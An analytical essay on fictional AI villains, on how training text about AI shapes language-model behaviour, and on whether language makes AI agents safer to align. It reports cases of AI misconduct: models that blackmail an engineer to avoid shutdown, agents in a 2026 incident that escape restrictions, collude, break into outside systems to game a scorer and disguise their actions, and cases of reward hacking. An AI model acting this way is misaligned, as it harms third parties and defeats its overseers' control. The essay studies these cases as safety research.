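In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, an American computer called Colossus controls the country's nuclear missiles. Its builders have sealed it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. The two machines start with simple arithmetic, progress to mathematics that no human can follow, and build a shared language that their makers can't read. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus only later acquires a voice, which it uses to announce that it will end war by ruling the world. That goal is roughly the one its builders gave it, since they wanted it to prevent war. Language matters in this story as a way for the machines to cooperate rather than as a way for either to claim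 a will.

Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, is the clearest case of a machine that becomes self-aware. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives the exact minute when this happens. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. A planner without awareness would have had the same reason to fight back against the shutdown, although the film treats awareness as the turning point.

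Skynet never speaks in these early films, but it gives language to the human-looking killers it sends out. Berger and Ferguson explain in *You Gotta Listen to How People Talk* that the killers need it to find their way through a world full of signs, conversations and written records. Their English is imperfect. One of them, reprogrammed to protect a boy, drops him on the ground when he shouts "Let go of me!" The same machine reveals that Skynet sets a switch to read-only before sending its killers out alone, and another character guesses that Skynet doesn't want them to think too much. Skynet's builders failed to take a similar precaution against Skynet.

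| Story | Role of speech | What makes the machine or creature dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | He learns it before making his demands | Resentment |
| *R.U.R.* | The robots have it while they still obey | Resentment and a wish to rule |
| *2001* | HAL has it from the start and reads lips to discover the threat | Goal pursuit |
| *Colossus* | It gains a voice after it has taken control | Goal pursuit |
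| *Terminator 2* | Skynet gives it to the machines it sends out | Self-awareness, followed by an attempt to shut it down |

None of the five plots depends on freedom in the sense philosophers discuss, such as whether HAL or Colossus could have done otherwise. All of these characters disobey, but disobedience requires only a goal that differs from the one a master has in mind.

### Danger without a voice or a will

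Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) departs from this pattern in almost every way. A heavily armed spaceship lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to its sister ship, whose crew died with plenty of food and water on board. The cause is clouds of tiny metal machines, each capable of very little by itself. When something disturbs them, they gather into a swarm and produce magnetic fields that wipe people's memories, leaving them as helpless as infants and unable to speak. The ship's biologist suggests the machines descend from robots that alien visitors left behind, and the small, simple ones won a long struggle against larger and cleverer ones. The swarm disables even the expedition's most powerful fighting machine, and the humans eventually leave.

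The swarm has no voice, no resentment and apparently no thoughts. Under Orseau and colleagues' test, it might even count as a device, if a short rule such as "gather around whatever disturbs you" predicted its behaviour well enough. On Millikan's account, its reactions would still have a function, because machines that reacted this way survived. Lem's story therefore shows how a system can defeat people without being much of an agent. This danger differs from the one in Carlsmith's argument, because the swarm doesn't try to extend its power and the crew can escape by going home.

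In Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006), a human crew meets an alien vessel that answers them in idiomatic English, which it has learned from human transmissions. The crew's linguist concludes that it doesn't understand what it is saying. The creatures on board are highly intelligent but, as far as the crew can tell, not conscious. One character reasons that such creatures would take human conversation for an attack, since so much of it is about the speakers' selves and decoding it wastes effort. Although the creatures are aliens, the novel separates intelligence and fluent speech from consciousness, which stories about machines usually combine. Language models have since made fluency without clear signs of consciousness familiar. The computer on the crew's own ship also takes control without rebelling, by directing the crew through their commander because people dislike taking orders from machines.

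Some machines in fiction are dangerous only because of what people do with them. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, as the Royal Society describes it, humanity depends on a single vast system and worships it, until it fails. The giant robot in the Japanese comic *Tetsujin-28* works by remote control, so whether it does harm depends on who holds the controls. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with Japanese fiction, where intelligent machines more often appear as friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

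### What the stories do to public understanding

The Royal Society's report draws on four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. It presents their conclusions, not a systematic review of evidence. In one contribution, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal group stories about AI by the hopes and fears they express. Each extreme hope has a corresponding fear. For instance, AI might free people from work or make them obsolete, and it might keep them company or estrange them from one another. Machines that could defend people could also enslave or destroy them.

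The report gives several reasons why rebellious humanoids dominate. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form. Films need characters with bodies so that actors can play them. Conflict holds an audience's attention, and stories about a perfect world are usually dull. Studios also prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. As a result, British news outlets often illustrate articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator.

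The main worry at the workshops was that false fears distract people from existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and lead governments to regulate the wrong things. In *Scary Robots*, a survey of the British public, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan found that 42 per cent of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Of eight common stories about the future of AI, only two caused more excitement than concern. The survey doesn't show that fiction caused these attitudes, because people also learn about AI from the news and from using it.

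There is less evidence on free will. List cites research by Astobiza (2024) suggesting that people generally don't believe AI systems have free will. People can evidently enjoy films about machines with a will of their own without believing that such machines exist. But these films may teach someone that a machine must acquire a will before it turns on its makers. If that person is also sure that computers have no will, they may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Astobiza's finding is consistent with this concern, but it doesn't show that people reason this way.

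Fiction also arguably gets something important right. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, found that control and its loss were a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public raised the same concern when the Royal Society brought them together with scientists to discuss machine learning. HAL and Colossus illustrate the risk argument quite accurately. In both stories, people give a capable system a goal and a great deal of power, and it resists when they try to stop it. Fear can be useful too. Some participants thought that frightening images of nuclear power had helped make its engineers take safety seriously.

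The 2018 report describes many of the issues in these stories as decades or even centuries away, but it predates language agents, and that judgement now looks much less secure. The stronger criticism of the stories is that they encourage people to look for the wrong warning signs. A viewer who learned from *Terminator 2* to watch for the moment of awakening might ask a machine whether it is self-aware and relax when it answers no. Finding out what the machine does when someone tries to switch it off would be more useful.

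### Stories as training data

Stories can't influence the text-free maze agent, but a language model trains on both science fiction and serious discussion of AI risk. If developers then tell it to act as an AI assistant, it may behave badly because its training text has led it to expect that of an AI. In 2025 Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the theorem about shutdown, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) had already suggested that more varied stories could improve the language and data that go into AI systems.

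Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four fairly small language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including text about fictional characters such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction passages and film plots, and they described AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

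The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Only some of the questions involved situations that the artificial documents also covered.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
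|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The results support the idea that what a model reads about AI affects how it answers, but the evidence is weaker for text about hostile AI than for text about well-behaved AI. Random choices would produce 50 per cent misaligned answers, so even the model trained on extra bad examples had no real preference for the bad option. Its small increase in misaligned answers also disappeared on the other questions. After the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, the model trained on bad examples gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. However, bad examples added only near the end of the initial training had a lasting effect. The model trained on good examples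 kept its advantage, giving 9 per cent misaligned answers when Tice and colleagues instructed the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed technical discussion of AI along with the stories. Tice and colleagues tested stories separately, but only ones about well-behaved AI. They rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a loyal artificial companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because the documents resembled the test questions. The test is also limited, because choosing between two written answers is very different from acting over a long task.

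OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used some of the same documents on a larger model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. Good and bad examples had the expected effects on the original questions, though the differences were smaller. On most tests of conversation, the two kinds of document gave similar results, and both did at least as well as adding no documents. Tests where the model had to act, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, showed no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make the subject of misalignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

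Later training can also override what a model learned from documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on many documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships by a set of fair rules. The model was then trained on 8,192 decisions in which following the rules and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, it followed the rules 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the training decisions with ones that favoured profit over the rules reduced this to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the rules about as often in conversation. The study isn't about fiction, but it suggests that a few examples of what to do can affect a model's behaviour more than a large amount of description.

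Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have made the strongest claim about science fiction's effect on AI behavior. In tests set in an invented company, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model took the test for the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. In a firmer statement quoted by The Next Web (2026), the company blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

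To change these expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on artificial stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator explains its reasons. The stories reduced bad behaviour even though they were not about blackmail. Combined with other documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is stronger evidence that good stories help than Tice and colleagues' results, perhaps because these stories described the character's reasoning or because these models were more capable. But it doesn't show that hostile stories caused the blackmail, because training on good examples could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it behave badly.

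Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, came closer to testing the effect of hostile stories directly. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers found patterns of activity inside four models that helped to produce this change. When they strengthened one pattern in a well-behaved model, it gave misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated these patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination.

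Yet further training on those human-written documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, while training on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. The form of the text seems to matter as well as its subject, since the questions and answers showed the models how to respond, but the stories only described villains. The models' original training probably included many similar stories, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without any.

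## Whether language makes an artificial agent safer

Training on text exposes a model to stories about villains, but it also lets people tell the model what they want. An AI system looks harder to align with people's intentions if it can neither take instructions nor explain itself. LaCroix (2024) goes further in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, arguing that robust alignment is impossible without communication in language.

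### Unequal information

LaCroix's main argument runs as follows:

1. Aligning an AI system is a principal-agent problem, which is the economist's name for the difficulty of getting one party (the agent) to act on behalf of another (the principal).
2. Such problems come from unequal information, not from conflicting values as such.
3. Only a system of communication as rich as language can close complex gaps in information.
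4. Therefore, robust alignment requires language.

An agent can know things its principal doesn't. A job applicant knows her own abilities better than the employer does, and an insured driver can take risks the insurer never sees. LaCroix argues that conflicting values aren't enough to create a problem, because a principal who knew everything could write a contract that made the agent do what she wanted. A problem can also arise without any conflict. Suppose the principal thinks of a number, and both sides win a prize if the agent guesses it. They want the same thing, but the agent will probably guess wrong because it doesn't know the number. A simple signal would be enough here, but a system that has to act on complicated wishes needs much more information. Language can supply it because words combine into endless new sentences.

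The second premise is doubtful for powerful machines. A contract controls an agent only if the principal can enforce it, and a penalty would do little to deter a system that could resist being switched off. Knowing exactly what HAL intended would not get the locked-out astronaut in *2001* back into the ship. LaCroix acknowledges that the result about contracts comes from an idealised economic model and may not hold in the real world.

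LaCroix's other argument is about objective functions, the formulas that a system is trained to maximise or minimise, such as total reward. Early AI programs needed a hand-written rule for every situation, and they failed when situations became too varied. Machine learning removed the need for those rules, but engineers still write the objective by hand. He expects rigid objectives to fail for much the same reason, because a formula captures only part of what people value and their values change.

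He considers one possible exception, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. Someone who takes the longer road to work may like the view, want to avoid a toll or have a child to drop off. The method also assumes that people act in the best way for their goals, which they often don't. Even if behaviour were a good guide, asking people what they want would be much faster than watching them.

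### Useful or necessary

The point about speed supports only the claim that language is useful. LaCroix partly concedes this when he says his arguments at least make it plausible that language is "highly valuable" for alignment. There are several reasons to stop at this weaker claim.

Words can be ambiguous too. LaCroix compares the ambiguity of behaviour to Wittgenstein's puzzle about following a rule, but Wittgenstein's pupil is given the rule in words. Told to keep adding 2, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008 and thinks he is continuing in the same way. Language lets the teacher correct him quickly, but it doesn't prevent the misunderstanding.

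Engineers can also exchange information with a machine without language. Researchers read the Sokoban network's plans from its activations and changed those plans. Nobody knows whether this would work for a system with complicated goals.

LaCroix also relies on evidence that people pass on their values to children largely by talking. The Nicaraguan homesigners are a useful test of this, since they get on well with others without a public language. But they share a human nature with the people around them. LaCroix could answer that a machine would have much less in common with us and would therefore need language more.

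Whether LaCroix is right that robust alignment requires language depends on what "robust" means. He accepts that simple signals can align simple values. A guide dog will refuse an order to cross in front of a car, although the commands it knows have no grammar. If robust alignment means alignment with values that only language can convey, his claim is true by definition. If it means continuing to act as people would want in unfamiliar situations, experiments are needed to find out whether it requires language.

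LaCroix's claim is hard to test with language models. He thinks current ones learn the form of language without its meaning, so they lack the kind of communication he has in mind. He says a future model that understood language and was better aligned would support his claim. But a badly aligned model would not count against it, because he could say either that the model lacked real language or that language was not enough.

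### Goals in plain English

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) is more optimistic about language models. Its argument is about agents in which a language model does the reasoning and separate files hold sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

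They argue that this design eases three problems. The first is that rewards often fail to capture what engineers want. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent turned the red brick upside down instead. A language agent doesn't need a reward formula like this, because users can tell it to put the red brick on the blue one and rely on the model's common sense.

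The second problem is learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in CoinRun. In another example, an agent that had learned to collect shields to protect itself from monsters kept collecting them in a world without monsters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to understand that a shield is only a means. If the agent might confuse two goals that always went together in training, such as a colour and a shape, its users can tell it which one they care about.

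The third problem is that people can't easily read a neural network's reasoning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with Gato, a single network from DeepMind that handles text, images and games. Gato learned partly from text, but it can act without first writing a plan. The network inside a language agent is just as opaque, but people can read the agent's stored goals and plans, much as they can understand a colleague's reasons without examining her neurons.

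Instructions in English still don't cover every situation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, when it discovers intelligent life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might keep mining, but reply that a person might do the same and that the agent's reasoning would at least remain readable. They also accept that it may be safer not to build agents, and to use AI only to answer questions.

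### Revising Carlsmith's estimate

To estimate how much language agents would reduce the risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the last four of Carlsmith's six claims. They assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent able to make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the four claims gives a risk of about 10 per cent. His overall figure of 5 per cent was lower because it also allowed for the first two claims being false.

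Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents make claims 3 and 5 much less likely and claim 4 moderately less likely, because developers could state goals and limits in English, fewer situations would lead an agent to seek power, and people or weaker AI systems could read a dangerous plan in time to stop it. In one version of their estimate, they divide the probabilities of claims 3 and 5 by ten and the probability of claim 4 by two. In the other, they halve the probabilities of claims 3 and 5 and cut the probability of claim 4 by a quarter.

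| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 5. This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The first version cuts the risk by a factor of 200 and the second by a factor of about 5. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini settle on a roughly tenfold reduction. Their figures also include a forecast, which has proved right, that developers would widely adopt language agents because these agents are capable, easy to use and easier to understand.

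The calculation is fragile because all three reductions depend on the same assumption, that the goals and plans an agent states are the ones that guide it. If this is false, all three could fail together. Let p be the probability that it is true, and suppose that the risk goes back to 10 per cent if it is false:

risk = p × 0.05% + (1 − p) × 10%

If p is one half, the risk is about 5 per cent. Even with the larger reductions, someone would have to be about 90 per cent sure of the assumption to bring the risk down to 1 per cent.

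### Whether stated goals drive action

There was already some reason to doubt this assumption in 2023. Turpin and colleagues had found that when a question included a hint such as "I think the answer is (B)", language models sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the same mistake when they tested it. But an agent that reads emails and web pages will encounter plenty of biased text. In more recent experiments, models have also said one thing and done another. The model trained on trading decisions still endorsed fair rules in conversation after it had mostly stopped following them. AI developers now report that a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

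Another worry is that the language model inside an agent could have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered this unlikely because the model would not know that its answers were steering an agent, its weights would not change while the agent was running, and anyone could read a plan it stored in the agent's memory.

The first of these reasons is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents on tasks that take many steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to struggle with tasks that require practice, and suggested adding separate modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow skills. Developers went further and trained the language model itself this way. The user may still state the goal in English, but training reinforces whatever behaviour the scoring system accepts, so the problem of the upside-down brick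 can return.

### The attack on Hugging Face

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards but were not supposed to have internet access. They got around these restrictions, communicated without permission, and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model carried out most of the attack.

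*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

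OpenAI compares this to the racing boat that circled for points. The comparison is a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because these agents had instructions in English and didn't misunderstand them. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then took part. It is also a problem for LaCroix's second premise, because telling the agents more about what OpenAI wanted might not have helped. He could reply that OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, which is the kind of information gap he describes.

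Reinforcement learning probably played a part in the attack. OpenAI found that elaborate forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them, but it says only that this may have contributed to the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for future investigations, including whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs.

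The incident also tests the idea that people can stop a dangerous plan by reading it. The agents wrote a great deal about what they were doing. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Unusual activity involving login credentials finally alerted the company on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

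Readable reasoning was much more useful afterwards, when Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct why agents joined in. A network that acted without words would have left them far less evidence. But there was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed, though only on a small scale.

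Language also helped the agents cooperate. They divided up the work, asked one another for help and sometimes took on one another's goals. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. The agents were after a better score, not lasting power, and OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for the test. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could also say that an equally capable agent without language might have done the same thing and left no explanation. But the incident does weaken their reasons for lowering Carlsmith's probabilities. Suppose we restore his figures for claims 3 and 4 but still halve claim 5, because readable plans give people some chance of stopping an attack. The risk is then

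0.4 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.049

or about 5 per cent, which is half of what Carlsmith's figures imply and far above 0.05 per cent.

### Learning from video and action

Some researchers want to build capable agents that don't rely mainly on text. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a system that learns a world model largely by observation. It uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions whose predicted results best meet its objectives.

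Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) puts part of this into practice. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could then control a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere. The researchers gave it a picture of the result they wanted, and it searched for movements that would bring the scene closer to that picture. To do this, it predicted a more abstract description of future images rather than every detail.

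*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, describes DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside its own model of the game. Unlike Voyager, it used no language model and no human examples. The researchers rewarded each of twelve steps towards a diamond only once per game, so DreamerV3 couldn't keep collecting the same reward as the racing boat did.

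LeCun claims that his design would be safer than a language model. The system's most basic objectives would be built in and learning could not change them, which is meant to keep it from drifting toward bad behaviour. He has since argued that engineers could add guardrails that the system would have to respect whenever it planned an action. A language model's good behaviour comes from training, and a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get around that training.

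This is an advantage where engineers can write the guardrail precisely, such as a limit on how fast a robot arm moves when a person is nearby. It is much harder to write a formula for not deceiving anyone, and LeCun's built-in costs are the kind of fixed objective that LaCroix considers too rigid. A picture can also be a poor instruction. A robot given a photograph of a tidy kitchen can't tell from it whether it may throw away the dirty dishes. The robot's plans would also be hard to read, unless researchers could decode them as they did with the Sokoban network. V-JEPA 2 and DreamerV3 lack strategic awareness, so their record doesn't show whether guardrails would constrain a system that had it.

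### Lower risk by one route, higher by another

Of two equally capable agents, the one with language would probably be easier to align. People could correct it during a task, ask what it was planning and check at least some of what it wrote. Its answers might be false, and giving them wouldn't make it answerable in the full moral sense, but its supervisors could compare them with its behaviour.

In practice, language makes agents more capable, so a language agent is much more dangerous than the maze agent, even if its goals are easier to state.

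Inchul Yum (2024) argues that language could also increase risk by making alignment easier, because criminals and other malicious users could then control powerful systems more easily. He thinks the harm would probably outweigh the benefit. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that there may be a trade-off but objects to how Yum weighs it. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, could happen even if nobody solved the alignment problem. The list also leaves out the catastrophe that language agents are supposed to make less likely. Kirk-Giannini is right that we should count only the difference that easier alignment makes. But neither philosopher estimates how large that difference is, so it remains unclear whether the harm or the benefit would be greater.

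The most worrying system would be one that learned about the world from text but no longer planned in words people could read. It would have most of the abilities that language provides but few of the safeguards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warned in 2023 about advanced successors to Gato that would act in the physical world without stating their plans. Robots that learn partly from text but produce only movements already have this basic design, although they are far less capable than the systems Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini feared.
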